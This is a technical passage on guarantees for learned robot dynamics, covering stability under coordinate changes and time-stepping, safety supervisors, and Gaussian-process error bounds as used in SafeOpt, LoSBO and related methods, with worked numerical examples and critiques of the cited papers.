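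A change of coordinates can also provide stability without any correction. If z = φ(x) follows ż = −z and φ sends the target to zero, every motion in x converges to the target, with V = ‖φ(x)‖² as a Lyapunov function. *Fusion Dynamical Systems with Machine Learning in Imitation Learning* (Hu, Abu-Dakka et al., 2024) treats this as one of three main approaches to stable learned motion, along with Lyapunov functions and contraction. The model's accuracy depends on how flexible φ is.

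*Let the Dynamics Flow* (Pérez-Dattari, Leiva et al., 2026) combines learned coordinates with flow matching, a method that turns random noise into samples resembling the training data. This lets a robot choose at random between two demonstrated routes, where ordinary regression might average them into a path through the obstacle. One version of the model allows only sampled velocities that reduce V, so the robot converges whichever route it takes. Another only adds a penalty during training and gives up the strict guarantee. The test systems included a humanoid robot.

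A model can instead have the laws of mechanics built in. *L-Learning* (Quan and Li, 2026) trains a network to output a robot's kinetic and potential energy, and derives the equations of motion from these. The network's design keeps the kinetic energy positive for any weights. When unpowered, the model keeps its total energy constant, so it can't gain energy from nowhere, but it also doesn't converge to a target. This property is weaker than stability but more plausible for a real machine.

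For convergence, Quan and Li add a tracking controller with a term that gradually learns to cancel the model error. Their proof assumes that this error is nearly constant. If it isn't, dV/dt gains a term proportional to the error's rate of change, and this term can outweigh the others. Their equations contain no friction, so friction would be part of the model error, which would then jump whenever a joint reverses. In simulation, a two-joint arm using the method followed a sinusoidal path with an average tracking error of 0.009, compared with 0.022 for a tuned conventional controller. On a simulated quadrotor making sudden attitude changes, the method's average tracking error was slightly higher than the conventional controller's, at 0.107 compared with 0.098. They report no tests on hardware.

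### When the real system is not stable

Suppose that the true system is ẋ = 0.5x, which moves away from zero. With V = x² and α = 1, the model has to satisfy 2x · f̂ ≤ −x². For positive x this means f̂ ≤ −0.5x, so the closest the model can get to the true value of 0.5x is −0.5x. Every model in the family is therefore wrong by at least |x|. At x = 1, the joint moves outwards at 0.5 radians per second, and the model predicts that it moves inwards at the same speed or faster. A smaller α lowers the minimum error, but the error stays above 0.5|x| because any stable model has to predict inward motion.

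The same calculation works for any system and any given V. The smallest possible error at x is

max(0, ∇V · f + αV) / ‖∇V‖,

where f is the true rate of change. This is the size of the correction that the formula would make to a perfect prediction. It can be positive even for a stable system. If the truth is ẋ = −0.2x, the joint converges too slowly for α = 1, and with V = x² every model errs by at least 0.3|x|.

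These errors are dangerous because they make the system look safer than it is. A model constrained to be stable predicts that an inverted pendulum will return to upright without torque, so a planner may apply none. If the training data cover the unstable states, the problem causes a persistent training error, and an engineer can confirm the cause by checking whether an unconstrained model fits the same data better. If the data don't cover those states, the model predicts stability where nobody has observed it.

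Assuming a single stable resting point is harmless for a motion plan, since the designer decides where the motion should end. It is also reasonable for a passive machine that loses energy and has one resting position, but many machines don't fit that description. An unpowered joint with enough static friction can stop at a whole range of angles, so its model needs a stable set rather than a single target. A quadrotor or a balancing robot falls without control. Recordings of such a robot under a good controller will look stable, but they describe the robot and controller together, so a model fitted to them can't reliably predict how the robot will behave under a new controller.

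### Whether stability survives time steps

A proof about ẋ = f̂(x) concerns continuous motion, but a computer advances the state in steps. The simplest rule, forward Euler, multiplies the current velocity by the step length Δt and adds the result to the state. A robot that calculates a velocity and holds it until the next sensor reading follows roughly the same rule.

In the worked example, the model at (1, 0) predicts (−0.5, 1). One Euler step leads to (1 − 0.5Δt, Δt), where

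V = 1 − Δt + 1.25Δt².

V falls as long as the step is shorter than 0.8 seconds. But the correction does not limit sideways motion. If the sideways velocity were 10, V after one step would be 1 − Δt + 100.25Δt², which is below 1 only for steps shorter than about 0.00998 seconds. At 100 steps a second, V rises slightly. If a model circles the target in this way everywhere, its exact motions spiral inwards, halving V every 0.7 seconds, but its Euler simulation at this rate slowly spirals outwards.

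*Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that forward Euler keeps its globally exponentially stable models stable if the step is short enough. How short depends on the trained model, so an engineer has to check the step length after training. Implicit methods avoid this limit by using a velocity from later in the step, but they require solving an equation at each step. Backward Euler uses the velocity at the end of the step. For a convex V, it reduces V by a factor of at least 1 + αΔt at any step length, so it suits Manek and Kolter's model. *Stability Preserving Data-driven Models With Latent Dynamics* (2022) uses the implicit midpoint rule, which preserves stability at any step length when V is quadratic.

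The integration method used in training also affects the stability of the learned model. *Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025) shows that a network trained through forward Euler steps can learn damping that the real system lacks. For example, a system might circle at 10 radians per second with no damping and be recorded every 0.01 seconds. The model whose Euler steps reproduce these data exactly has an inward velocity of 0.5 and a sideways velocity of almost 10 at distance 1 from the centre. Its equation therefore describes an inward spiral, which an engineer could mistake for evidence of stability.

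### Certifying the motion at the control layer

In *Learning from Demonstrations Meets Symbolic Control*, Kumar, Anand and colleagues (2026) correct the learned motion as the robot moves instead of requiring it to be stable. They divide the possible positions and velocities of the robot's hand into a grid of cells. Before the robot moves, a program certifies the cells from which the hand can always reach the goal without hitting an obstacle, for any disturbance within a given bound. It stores suitable accelerations for each certified cell in a table. While the robot follows the learned motion, a supervisor predicts where the next command will lead. If the hand might leave the certified cells, the supervisor replaces the command with one from the table.

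In 300 simulated trials, most of them with obstacles, pushes or both, this supervisor succeeded in 95.67 per cent and had no collisions. A safety filter based on Lyapunov and barrier functions, tested for comparison, succeeded in 65.67 per cent and collided in 18 per cent. Twelve of the supervisor's 13 failures occurred with motions learned by a neural network. Failures came mainly from running out of time and from joint limits, which the grid can't represent because it describes only the hand. On a real Franka arm, the hand stopped between 8.8 and 9.6 millimetres from the goal, just within the 10-millimetre tolerance.

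The guarantee holds only if the obstacle map is correct and the safety distance covers the whole hand and tool. The difference between the commanded and actual acceleration must also stay within the disturbance bound used to compute the table. The theorem assumes that bound, so the supervisor does not need a stable model but does need a valid error bound for the robot.

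## Bounding the model's error with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a regression method that returns a prediction and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation is small near the training data and grows farther away, which makes it a natural starting point for an error bound. Turning it into a guaranteed bound requires an assumption about the true dynamics, and researchers have used two quite different ones.

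### From a kernel to a prediction

Suppose engineers have a physics model of the elbow joint and want to learn what it misses. Let g(x) be the missing part of the joint's acceleration, where x contains everything that g may depend on, such as angle, velocity and torque. Each measurement y is the recorded acceleration minus the physics model's prediction, so it equals g(x) plus noise.

The kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely g at one input should resemble g at another. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

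k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

Here a is the typical size of g that the engineers expect before they see any data, and the length scale ℓ is roughly the distance over which g changes appreciably. The Gaussian process treats the values of g at any set of inputs as jointly normal random variables with mean zero and covariances k. Conditioning on n measurements gives a new normal distribution at every x, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x):

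μ(x) = kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ kₓ.

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, kₓ is the vector of kernel values between x and each training input, y is the vector of measurements, and s² is the noise variance. The mean μ(x) is a weighted sum of the measurements, with weights w = (K + s²I)⁻¹kₓ. The learned model is the physics model plus μ(x), so its error is g(x) − μ(x).

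For example, with a = ℓ = 1, a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and a single measurement of 0.5 at a velocity of 1 radian per second, the process predicts 0.50 with σ = 0.10 at that velocity. At 2 radians per second it predicts 0.30 with σ = 0.80. At 4 radians per second it predicts 0.01 with σ = 1.00, so the measurement has almost no effect there, leaving the physics model's prediction and the initial uncertainty.

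The formula for σ doesn't include the measured values. A measurement of 5 instead of 0.5 would give the same σ, even though a value five standard deviations from zero suggests that the engineers chose a poor kernel.

### Why the standard deviation is not yet a bound

If the Gaussian process describes g correctly, the error at any one input is within 2σ(x) with a probability of about 95 per cent. But a Lyapunov or barrier argument is valid only if the bound holds simultaneously at every state in a region. For 100 states far enough apart that their errors are nearly independent, the probability that all the errors are within 2σ is only about 1 per cent.

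Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, point out that the bound also has to hold over time. A robot that keeps learning recalculates μ and σ after each measurement and relies on the new values every time. What it needs is a uniform error bound, a function η(x) for which

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ η(x) for all x, with probability at least 1 − δ.

In practice η is a multiple of σ(x), sometimes with a small extra term. The hard part is proving that the multiple is large enough.

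### A fixed function with a bounded norm

One approach treats g as a fixed function that is not too complex for the kernel. Start with functions that are weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, zᵢ), with centres zᵢ and weights αᵢ. Their RKHS norm is given by

‖g‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ).

These sums, together with their limits under this norm, form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The norm is large for functions that take large values or vary quickly relative to the length scale. The assumption is that ‖g‖ ≤ B for some known B, which engineers have to obtain from knowledge of the robot.

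The space has an inner product ⟨·,·⟩, a generalised dot product, and taking the inner product of g with the bump k(·, x) returns the value g(x). If the measurements are free of noise, the prediction is Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ), so

g(x) − μ(x) = ⟨g, k(·, x) − Σ wᵢ k(·, xᵢ)⟩.

An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The length of g is at most B, and multiplying out the length of the second function gives exactly σ(x). Hence

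|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ Bσ(x) at every x.

The bound involves no probability. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) also shows that the bound is tight, since at each x some function in the space reaches it. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, therefore describe σ(x) as the worst-case error for functions of norm 1. When g is random, σ(x) measures a typical error instead.

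Noise adds a second error, because the prediction is a weighted sum of noisy measurements. At a single x, that error has a standard deviation of at most (R/s)σ(x), where R is the scale of the real noise and s² is the variance used in the formulas. Covering all inputs and all times together costs more. Fiedler and colleagues give the most commonly used result, from Chowdhury and Gopalan in 2017, as |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) with

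β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The number γ is the maximum information gain, which is the most information about g that the robot could have gained from the same number of measurements by choosing the best inputs. It grows as the robot collects data, so β grows too, but for smooth kernels γ grows slowly enough that βσ can still shrink.

This formula requires s² to be at least 1, even when the real noise is much smaller. In the example with one measurement, setting s² = 1 raises σ at the measured velocity from 0.10 to 0.71. Other valid formulas avoid this restriction, and the choice of formula affects how well a controller performs. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) compared controllers that used different bounds in a simulated safe-control benchmark with δ = 0.001. The success rate was lowest with a bound derived from Abbasi-Yadkori's work.

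### A random draw and an imaginary grid

In *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control*, Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2019) avoid B and γ by assuming that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process and that the noise is normal. Given the data, the error at any one input is then normally distributed with standard deviation σ(x), and it exceeds √β σ(x) with probability at most e^(−β/2).

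Now cover the region with a grid so fine that every x is within a distance τ of some grid point. If the grid has M points, the chance that the error exceeds √β σ at any of them is at most the sum of the M separate chances, M e^(−β/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

β = 2 ln(M/δ).

Between grid points, continuity takes over. Moving from x to the nearest grid point changes g by at most L_g τ and μ by at most L_μ τ, where L_g and L_μ are their Lipschitz constants. It changes σ by at most some amount ω(τ), which the kernel and data determine. Adding these changes gives the bound for every x in the region:

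|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β σ(x) + (L_g + L_μ)τ + √β ω(τ).

The grid exists only in the proof, so nobody has to evaluate anything on it and M can be enormous. For a cube with edges of length 1, Lederer and colleagues use M = (1 + 1/τ)^d in d dimensions. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, this gives 101 points in one dimension and a factor √β of

√(2 ln(101/0.01)) ≈ 4.3.

In twelve dimensions M is about 10²⁴, but the factor is only about 11. The formula slightly undercounts in high dimensions because the cell centres of a grid with spacing τ are τ√d/2 from the nearest grid point, which is more than τ once d exceeds 4. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) uses (√d/2τ)^d instead, which changes the two factors to 4.1 and 11.5.

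A grid constant of 0.01 is too coarse in practice because it makes the term √β ω(τ) too large. With the kernel from the earlier example, 81 measurements and a noise variance of 0.01, the formula from Lederer and colleagues gives almost 10 for ω(0.01), while σ never exceeds 1. Reducing τ to 10⁻⁸, the value they chose in their own simulations, lowers ω to about 0.01 but raises √β from 4.3 to 6.8 in one dimension and from 11 to 21 in twelve. With a grid this fine, a crude estimate of L_g also has little effect on the bound. This matters because their method for deriving L_g from the kernel overestimated it by a factor of 10 to 100 in one test.

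### What the probability covers

A figure of 99 per cent means something different under each assumption. With a bounded RKHS norm, g is fixed and only the measurements are random. If engineers repeated the data collection many times on the same joint, at most 1 per cent of the repetitions would give a bound that fails anywhere.

Under Lederer's assumption, g is also random, as if the joint came from a factory whose joints vary exactly as the kernel describes. The bound fails for at most 1 per cent of all combinations of joint and dataset, but those failures could be concentrated in a few unusual joints, for which the bound fails almost every time. To rely on the bound, someone who owns one robot has to believe that the kernel fairly describes what its dynamics might have been.

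Assuming that the function has a bounded RKHS norm doesn't include assuming that it is a draw from the Gaussian process, or vice versa. Kanagawa and colleagues explain that when the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, as it does for the squared exponential kernel, a draw is rougher than the functions in the RKHS and lies outside it with probability one. A theorem about functions with bounded norm therefore doesn't cover a typical draw. A theorem that holds for draws with 99 per cent probability could also fail for every function in the RKHS, because those functions together have probability zero. Kanagawa and colleagues add that the difference is small, since under suitable conditions a draw belongs to a slightly larger RKHS and functions in the original one can approximate it well.

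Draws from a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel are infinitely smooth. They can approximate any continuous function, because for any tolerance there is some positive probability that a draw stays within that tolerance of the function. Lederer and colleagues present their assumption as the weaker one, writing that the draws make up the space of all continuous functions, while the kernel's RKHS contains only analytic functions, which are extremely smooth. But the space of all continuous functions is what the draws can approximate, rather than what the process typically produces. The guarantee therefore does not cover a joint whose friction curve has a sharp kink where the joint reverses. Such a curve is continuous, so draws can come close to it, but the probability that a draw has a kink is zero.

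*Formal Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression* (2022) notes that functions in the squared exponential RKHS can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded region. But as the approximation to a kinked curve improves, its RKHS norm grows without limit, so no norm bound B covers the curve itself.

The probability that a draw comes close to a given function can also be tiny. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible dynamics from the process and accept a controller only if it satisfies a slightly tightened limit on expected cost under all of them. Their proof needs at least one draw to lie within a distance ζ of the truth everywhere. If the true function has q outputs, each with RKHS norm at most B, the chance for a single draw is at least

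exp(−q(½B² + φ(ζ))),

where φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 3 and four outputs, the first term alone reduces this to e⁻¹⁸, so the theorem demands at least 300 million draws for 99 per cent confidence. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice. In simulated swing-up tasks with a pendulum and a cart-pole, their method kept within the cost limit throughout training, while a version that used only the mean prediction μ broke it in both tasks.

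### How data needs grow with dimension

In high dimensions, σ is a bigger problem than the factor in front of it. The bound is useful only if both are small, and σ is small only near data. In the earlier example, one measurement reduces σ to 0.14 at a distance of 0.1, but only to 0.80 at a distance of 1. The number of measurements needed to cover a region therefore grows exponentially with its dimension. The table shows Lederer's factor for a unit cube with δ = 0.01, using the 2019 count of grid points, next to the number of measurements in a grid with ten along each axis.

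| Dimensions | Factor, τ = 0.01 | Factor, τ = 10⁻⁸ | Measurements at ten per axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 9.1 | 100 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 11.0 | 21.2 | 10¹² |

An arm with six joints has twelve state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint, not counting the torques. Measuring every combination of ten values per variable would take 10¹² measurements, or about 32 years at 1,000 measurements a second. Halving the spacing between measurements doubles the number needed in one dimension and multiplies it by 4,096 in twelve.

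A robot may not need data from the whole region. Lederer and colleagues show that σ can shrink to zero at a point even if the data lie only along a line through it. A robot that repeats one motion could get a tight bound along that motion by collecting data there. The bound widens again if someone pushes the arm aside or the planner chooses a new route. Engineers can also choose a longer length scale for some directions or build more of the known physics into the model. Each measurement then reduces the uncertainty over a larger part of the region, but the guarantee depends on that choice being right.

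### Tracking a path with a two-joint arm

Lederer and colleagues use their bound to limit how far a robot strays from a desired path. Their basic system is a joint with angle x₁ and velocity x₂ that obeys

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = g(x) + u.

Here g contains all of the unknown dynamics, with no separate physics model. The controller subtracts the prediction μ(x), adds the desired acceleration, and corrects the remaining errors e₁ in angle and e₂ in velocity. It combines these into a single number, r = λe₁ + e₂ with λ > 0, and applies the feedback −k_c r − λe₂, where k_c is the gain. The combined error then follows

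dr/dt = g(x) − μ(x) − k_c r.

If the model error is at most η, then |r| shrinks towards η/k_c, by the same argument as for the elbow joint but with V = r²/2. In the long run, the error in angle is at most η/(k_c λ). With η = 2, k_c = 7 and λ = 1, this is 0.29 radians, or about 16 degrees. More data near the path reduce η and therefore lower this limit.

The theorem in the 2019 paper gives a smaller limit, η/(k_c√(λ² + 1)), on the combined length of e₁ and e₂. This limit is wrong. If the model error is constant at η, the joint settles at e₂ = 0 and e₁ = η/(k_c λ), which for λ = 1 is 41 per cent above the limit. The mistake arises because r can be small while e₁ and e₂ are both large with opposite signs. The 2021 paper avoids it by using a Lyapunov function that is positive whenever e₁ and e₂ are not both zero.

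The first simulation used an invented two-dimensional system that had to follow a circle in the plane of angle and velocity. The 81 training points covered only angles between 0 and 3, while the desired angle ranged from −2 to 2. The guaranteed region around the path was small where there were data and large where there were none. The actual tracking error also grew where there were no data, but it was much smaller than the guaranteed region.

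The second simulation used a planar arm with two joints, and so four state variables. The 81 training points lay between −1 and 1 in every variable, which would make three per axis on a regular grid. The bound had to hold between −π and π in every variable, a region about 100 times as large by volume. With τ = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.01, the factor in front of σ is about 13. Lederer and colleagues assumed they knew the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. They gave both joints a sinusoidal path to follow. After an initial phase, the arm stayed inside the calculated region and the joints converged towards their paths.

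They calculated this region from the faulty limit, so the simulation shows that the controller worked but not that the theorem explains why. In 2021, Lederer and colleagues repeated the test using the corrected theorem, with 81 points spread between −1.5 and 1.5 and a gain of 15 instead of 7. They again calculated a region that the arm would not leave after the initial phase. Both tests were simulations that took the arm's true dynamics from a textbook.

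### Enlarging a region of attraction

A robot can also use the bound to decide where to collect its next measurement. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) start with a rough physics model, a Lyapunov function V, and a controller that works only close to the target. The goal is to improve the controller and enlarge the known region of attraction while keeping the robot inside it. They assume the physics model's error g has a bounded RKHS norm, so the learned model's error is at most βσ.

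Their model predicts the next state rather than a rate of change. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V, then V at the true next state is at most

V(predicted next state) + L_V βσ(x, u).

For each state on a grid, the algorithm checks that this worst case is lower than V at that state by at least a fixed margin, which accounts for the states between grid points. It then looks for the largest set V(x) ≤ V_max in which every grid state passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, that set lies inside the true region of attraction. Near the target, V is smaller than the margin and the check cannot succeed, so the algorithm assumes that the starting controller works in a small set around the target.

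To collect data, the robot may try any command whose worst-case next state is still inside the certified set. Suppose the set is |x| ≤ 1 and the error bound is 0.15. A command with a predicted next state of 0.80 is allowed, because the true next state is at most 0.95. A command with a predicted next state of 0.90 is not allowed, because the true next state could be as high as 1.05. Among the allowed combinations of state and command, the algorithm picks the one with the greatest uncertainty. The new measurement reduces σ nearby, so more grid states pass the check and the set can grow. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an idealised version of this procedure never leaves the region of attraction and, after finitely many measurements, has explored everything that a method with nearly exact knowledge of the explored states could have certified.

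They tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover beyond a certain angle. The physics model was linear, with too small a mass and no friction, so the controller based on it used too little torque and had only a small region of attraction. The new controller was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably and lay within the true one. The new controller also performed much better than the original, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

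However, the theorem doesn't cover that run, because Berkenkamp and colleagues found the theoretical β too conservative and set it to 2. They say this value gives a high-probability condition at each state separately, not over all states jointly. Even with the theoretical β, the method would be hard to transfer to a larger robot, because the stability check needs a grid of states. At 100 grid points per axis, the pendulum's two state variables require 10,000 checks, and the twelve state variables of a six-joint arm would require 10²⁴.

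## Choosing the constants in a Gaussian-process bound

Berkenkamp and colleagues followed a common practice in replacing the theoretical β with a fixed number. They used 2, and other groups have used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning robots safely with a Gaussian process, that used a β justified by theory. The usual formula for β contains the maximum information gain γ, which is hard to evaluate and makes the bound looser. But a 2012 doctoral thesis leads to a formula that a computer can evaluate from the data, and this formula usually gives a β much larger than 2.

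### The factor and what drives it

The formula is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

As in the previous section, B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function, R is the scale of the noise, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured inputs, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. λ is the noise variance, written s² there, and I is the identity matrix. The noise must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Fiedler and colleagues' general formula lacks a square root on the determinant, but their next line has the form above, as does the version in Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*.

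The determinant replaces γ and reflects how informative the actual measurements are about the function. With λ = 0.01 and a kernel that equals 1 at zero distance, a single measurement gives a log-determinant of 4.6. A hundred measurements at the same input give only 9.2, while a hundred at inputs very far apart give about 460.

Suppose that B = 10, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and the log-determinant is 20. Then

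β = 10 + √(20 + 9.2) ≈ 15.4.

Where σ is 0.05, the guaranteed error is 0.77 instead of the 0.10 that β = 2 would give. To reduce the guaranteed error to 0.10, engineers would have to make σ 7.7 times smaller, which would take about 60 times as many measurements if they repeated them at the same input.

Requiring higher confidence increases β only slightly in this formula. Reducing δ from 0.01 to one in a million raises β from 15.4 to 16.9, whereas doubling B instead raises it to 25.4. No choice of δ can justify β = 2 in this example, because β always exceeds B.

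### What happens with β = 2

Fiedler and colleagues tested the shortcut on 100 random functions of one variable, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function, they simulated 10,000 data sets, each with 100 measurements at random inputs between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked whether the function stayed within 2σ of the prediction on a fine grid from −2 to 2. The bound failed somewhere on the grid for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across functions.

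That standard deviation is close to the maximum possible, about 4,450, which would occur if the bound failed on every data set for some functions and on none for the others. Whether β = 2 works therefore depends mainly on the function, and collecting new data seldom helps. Many of the failures probably occurred outside the range of the data, where σ is close to 1. The bound allows an error of about 2 there, but a function with norm 10 can take values as large as 10.

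Fiedler and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether such failures lead to unsafe actions. They used SafeOpt, which searches for the controller setting with the best score and may try only settings that it can show to score above a safety threshold. It calculates the lower limit μ − βσ at settings it already considers safe, then uses a known Lipschitz constant to extend the safe set to neighbouring settings. The bound is the same as for model error, although the unknown function here is a score. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function of norm 10. It tried no unsafe settings when β was calculated from the true norm with δ = 0.01, but it tried at least one in 1,338 runs when the assumed norm was 2.5 instead of 10.

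This function is the worst of the 100 they tested. The results across all 100 are less alarming on average, and they also show the drawback of using the valid bound. Final performance is the score at the setting the algorithm selects as best, on a scale from 0 per cent at the safety threshold to 100 per cent at the function's maximum.

| Choice of β | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
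|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Calculated, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Calculated, B = 10 (true) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Calculated, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With B = 2.5, the rate of unsafe runs, averaged over functions, is below the 1 per cent that δ = 0.01 permits. But the guarantee applies to each function separately, and the worst function has 13 times the permitted rate. An engineer tuning one robot has only one function and doesn't know whether its rate exceeds the limit.

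### Why nobody can look up the norm

The calculated β is only as reliable as B, the assumed upper limit on the function's RKHS norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways to express this norm and found none that turns ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Some approximate the norm from the function's exact values at finitely many inputs, but noisy measurements don't provide exact values, and the results are generally lower limits. Others break the function into waves of different frequencies and penalise the high ones, which explains what the norm measures but doesn't supply a number.

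The kernel of Jagdt and colleagues, a periodic version of the squared exponential kernel, shows the difficulty. A function in its RKHS is a sum of sine and cosine waves with amplitudes αₘ, and its norm is given by

‖g‖² = Σ αₘ² / cₘ.

To match a squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ, the weight cₘ of a wave with angular frequency ν must be proportional to exp(−ℓ²ν²/2). With ℓ = 1, a wave of frequency 10 has a norm about 26 billion times that of a wave of frequency 2 with the same amplitude. If the faster wave had a millionth of the amplitude, its norm would still be about 26,000 times as large. An engineer may know the greatest friction torque in a joint and how quickly friction changes with speed, but ordinary measurements would not reveal a ripple that small.

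The ripple wouldn't matter to the robot, and an engineer could count it as measurement error. B would then have to limit the norm of a smoothed version of the dynamics, which is also unknown. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) conclude that it is currently impossible to derive an upper limit on the norm from typical engineering knowledge.

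Many other uses of kernels avoid the problem because their theory only requires the norm to be finite, but a safety bound requires its actual value before the first experiment. Engineers can't find this value by trial and error because each error may damage the robot. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows what value is high enough, and a large B can stop the robot from exploring at all. In the table, doubling B from its true value raised the share of runs that never got started from 30 to 68 per cent.

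### When the kernel is wrong

B also depends on the kernel. With the periodic kernel, doubling the length scale from 1 to 2 multiplies the RKHS norm of a wave of frequency 3 by about 600. Some functions are no longer in the RKHS when the length scale increases, and then no finite B is valid.

Fiedler and colleagues tested this error with Matérn kernels, which suit rougher functions. They gave the algorithm the true norm but a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe steps in 12.57 per cent of all runs and in 9.43 per cent of runs on the worst function. These figures can't both be right, since the rate across all functions can't exceed the rate on the worst one, but both are far above the permitted 1 per cent.

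A length scale of one fifth of the true value made the search less effective, but no safety violations were reported. For a squared exponential kernel in one dimension, dividing the length scale by five raises the norm by a factor of at most √5, about 2.2. A length scale that is too short is therefore safer than one that is too long, provided that the norm bound B allows for this factor. Using a squared exponential kernel for functions generated with a Matérn kernel made almost no difference to performance when the length scale was right, even though the theorem doesn't generally cover that case.

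Engineers usually fit the length scale to the data, often repeatedly during learning. Each new fit changes the norm that B must bound, and Fiedler and colleagues note that guarantees for this practice are only slowly emerging.

### Using a Lipschitz constant instead

Fiedler and colleagues remove the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), assumes that the score f has a known Lipschitz constant L and that the noise never exceeds a known limit E. If the robot has measured a score y at setting x₁, then at every other setting x

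f(x) ≥ y − E − L‖x − x₁‖.

The algorithm may try x only if the right-hand side is at least the safety threshold. With y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 3 and a threshold of 0, it may try any setting within 0.3 of x₁. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose among the safe settings, so a poor kernel or a poor β can slow the search but can't make it unsafe.

In the same tests, LoSBO had no unsafe runs, failed to get started in 0.018 per cent of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9 per cent. Its safety guarantee contains no probability δ, but it depends entirely on L and E. Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function and added 10 per cent. The true function is unknown on a real robot, so L would have to come from physics, a detailed simulation or an estimate with its own assumptions. They have not proved that LoSBO eventually explores everything it safely could, and they suspect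 that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

The same inequality can bound model error directly. Given a measurement at x₁, the unknown function at x lies within E + L‖x − x₁‖ of the measured value. This interval widens linearly with distance, so a large L requires dense data to keep it narrow.

### Estimating the norm from data

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as difficult as estimating the norm. They estimate the norm instead. At each step, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise. It discards some of the functions with the largest norms and uses the largest remaining norm as B. A neural network also sets a minimum for B, but the guarantee doesn't depend on it.

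The theorem states that, with confidence 1 − κ, B is large enough with probability at least 1 − γ. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the rule lets the algorithm discard nearly 80 of the 1,000 norms. In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the estimate was too low for two functions. The algorithm also tuned two gains of a controller that balances a real pendulum on a rotating arm, and all 30 experiments were safe.

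The method can also use a separate norm for each small region around the data. A function is often smoother near the settings already tried than in unsafe regions, where a small change may make the robot unstable. A local norm can therefore be much smaller than the global one, which makes the bound tighter.

The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the true function. The user still has to choose how many kernel bumps the random functions contain and how large their coefficients may be, and these choices limit the norms that the algorithm can generate.

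An earlier version, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), shows the influence of the data more clearly. For a function with norm 1, the estimate had to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. With few measurements, the estimate thus depends heavily on the range of coefficients the user chose. *PACSBO* warns that its assumption can fail when the true norm is very large, measurements are few and that range is too small. This is a serious weakness because a robot needs a valid bound most when it has little data.

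Even if the assumption holds, the 2025 guarantee is weaker than one with a known norm. With δ = 0.01, the probability that the whole run is safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent, and this bound holds with 99 per cent confidence.

### Tighter bounds when the norm is known

Other recent work takes B as given and tightens the rest of the bound. The standard formula can be loose. In the previous section's example, with one measurement at 1 radian per second, σ is 0.80 at 2 radians per second. With B = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β = 13.7 and an error bound of 10.9. But a function with norm 10 can't exceed 10 anywhere, so this bound is looser than the one that holds without any measurement.

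The formula multiplies its noise term by σ, which is largest far from the data. Noise there has little effect, because it enters the prediction only through the weights w on the measurements. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* therefore bounds the two sources of error separately:

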